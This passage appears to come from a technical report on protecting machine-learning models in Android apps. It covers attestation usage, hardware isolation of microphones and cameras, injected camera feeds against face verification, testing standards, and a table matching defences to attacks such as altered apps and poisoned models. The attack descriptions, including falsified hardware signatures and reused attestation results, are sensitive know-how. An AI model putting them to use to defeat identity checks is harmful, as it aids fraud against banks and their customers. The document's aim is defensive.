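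Few apps seem to use attestation. MacDonald and Herwig downloaded 125,421 apps in April 2025, searched them for traces of Play Integrity or SafetyNet, and found neither in about 90%. By their counts, about 9% of apps with more than a million downloads and 2.5% of banking apps referred to Play Integrity. Many of the other banking apps with any trace referred only to SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025. The search doesn't show whether a server acts on the attestation result, and it would miss attestation services from other companies.

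### Isolating the microphone or camera

A trusted execution environment can protect the input if it controls the device that records it. *OFFLINE MODEL GUARD* describes a design for speech recognition in which an isolated program asks the phone's protected system to read the microphone. The protected system writes the recording into memory that the program can read. The recording bypasses Android, so malicious software there cannot replace it.

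On a development board, the isolated program processed 100 one-second recordings of spoken words in 387 milliseconds, compared with 379 milliseconds without protection. Accuracy was 75% in both cases. These times exclude the microphone. The paper reports about 0.3 milliseconds for a switch into the protected system, which would hardly matter for a one-second recording, but it does not measure the total time from microphone to answer.

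The actual slowdown could be much larger, because the design also has to prevent other software from reading data in the processor's shared cache. *OFFLINE MODEL GUARD* assumes that keeping protected data out of this cache has little effect on speed, but Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *LEAP*, tested the underlying isolation technique and found that models ran 10.58 times slower on average with the shared cache turned off. The exact factor is uncertain because they were evaluating a competitor to their own system and had to rebuild it from a published description.

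LEAP runs protected code in a small Linux system with its own processor core and memory. To reserve a device such as the Wi-Fi chip for this system, LEAP has Android release it and then blocks Android's access to the memory addresses used to control it. On the same type of development board, removing Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or the graphics chip from Android took 33 to 43 milliseconds, and handing the device to the protected system took another 121 to 188 milliseconds. Starting the protected system took 532 milliseconds and used 128 MB of memory.

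Sun and colleagues did not test a camera. Their method works only with devices that have a separately loadable driver and that Android can temporarily do without. Apps with a live preview are difficult to support because Android has to display the frames. The protected system could copy the frames back to Android, but copying 1 MB took 22 milliseconds, about two thirds of the time available for each frame at 30 frames per second.

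Isolation also has to start before the model runs. In LEAP's worked example, the ordinary part of the app passes the input to the protected part, which runs the model, so the developer would have to move the pre-processing into the protected part as well. Even then, an altered app could ignore the protected part's answer and report that it found no face. The protection is therefore most useful when a server receives the answer and can verify that it came from the protected part.

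App developers cannot simply add either system to their customers' phones. LEAP requires changes to the phone's firmware, and *OFFLINE MODEL GUARD* reports using a development board because most manufacturers restrict access to the necessary hardware functions. Even a protected camera would film a face on a screen just as it films a real one.

### Detecting a false camera feed

In a presentation attack on face verification, someone holds a photograph, mask or screen in front of the real camera. In an injection attack, software replaces the camera's picture. A liveness check designed for presentation attacks might look for the edge of a screen or the flatness of a photograph, but an injected video may contain neither.

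To detect injection, an app can check the phone for virtual cameras, emulators and signs of rooting, and a server can use Play Integrity to check whether the device is certified. These checks might have hindered the Shanghai tax fraud, which used customised phones. But the toolkit that Cybernews investigated in 2026 could falsify a phone's hardware signature, and an attacker might also submit a Play Integrity result from another phone.

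The server can also test whether the video responds to an unpredictable change. For example, it might tell the app to light the person's face with a random sequence of screen colours. With four colours and five flashes, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, so a recording made in advance would match by chance only about once in a thousand attempts. The check takes a few seconds. It is much weaker against software that generates the false face live, because that software can add the requested colours.

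Presentation attacks and injection attacks also have separate test standards. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing whether a product detects presentation attacks, so passing it is no evidence that the product detects injected video. The European standards body CEN published a technical specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024. An international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, was still in preparation in 2025. A bank buying a face-verification product should ask which document and edition the laboratory used. Even a good result covers only the attack tools that the laboratory tried.

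### Which checks work against which attacks

In the table, "demonstrated" means an experiment showed the check working against the attack or a close equivalent. "Reasoned" means the effect follows from how the check works, but the research described here contains no direct test. "No" means the check offers no useful protection.

None of the checks reliably defends against a poisoned model, because the fault is already in the developer's own file. A stored test picture would reveal a backdoor only if it happened to contain the trigger.

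| Check | Altered app copy | False camera feed | Crafted image | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference pipeline | Demonstrated for accidental faults; reasoned for an altered copy that the developer can examine | No | Reasoned, if the picture exploits resizing and the reference resizes differently | No, if the reference uses the same model |
| Stored test pictures | Reasoned, unless the attacker removes them | No | No | Reasoned, only if a picture contains the trigger |
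| Input limits | Reasoned, for some changes | No | Reasoned, if the picture exploits resizing | No |
| Pre-processing inside the model | Reasoned, for scaling errors but not rotation | No | No | No |
| Signature check in the app | Demonstrated on copies with altered models | No | No | No |
| Play Integrity with a server | Reasoned from Google's documentation | Reasoned, if the feed requires an altered phone | No | No |
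| Isolated input device | Reasoned, if the pre-processing is also isolated and a server verifies the answer | Reasoned, for injection but not for a screen in front of the camera | No | No |
| Detection of false feeds | No | Reasoned, but weaker against live face-swapping | No | No |
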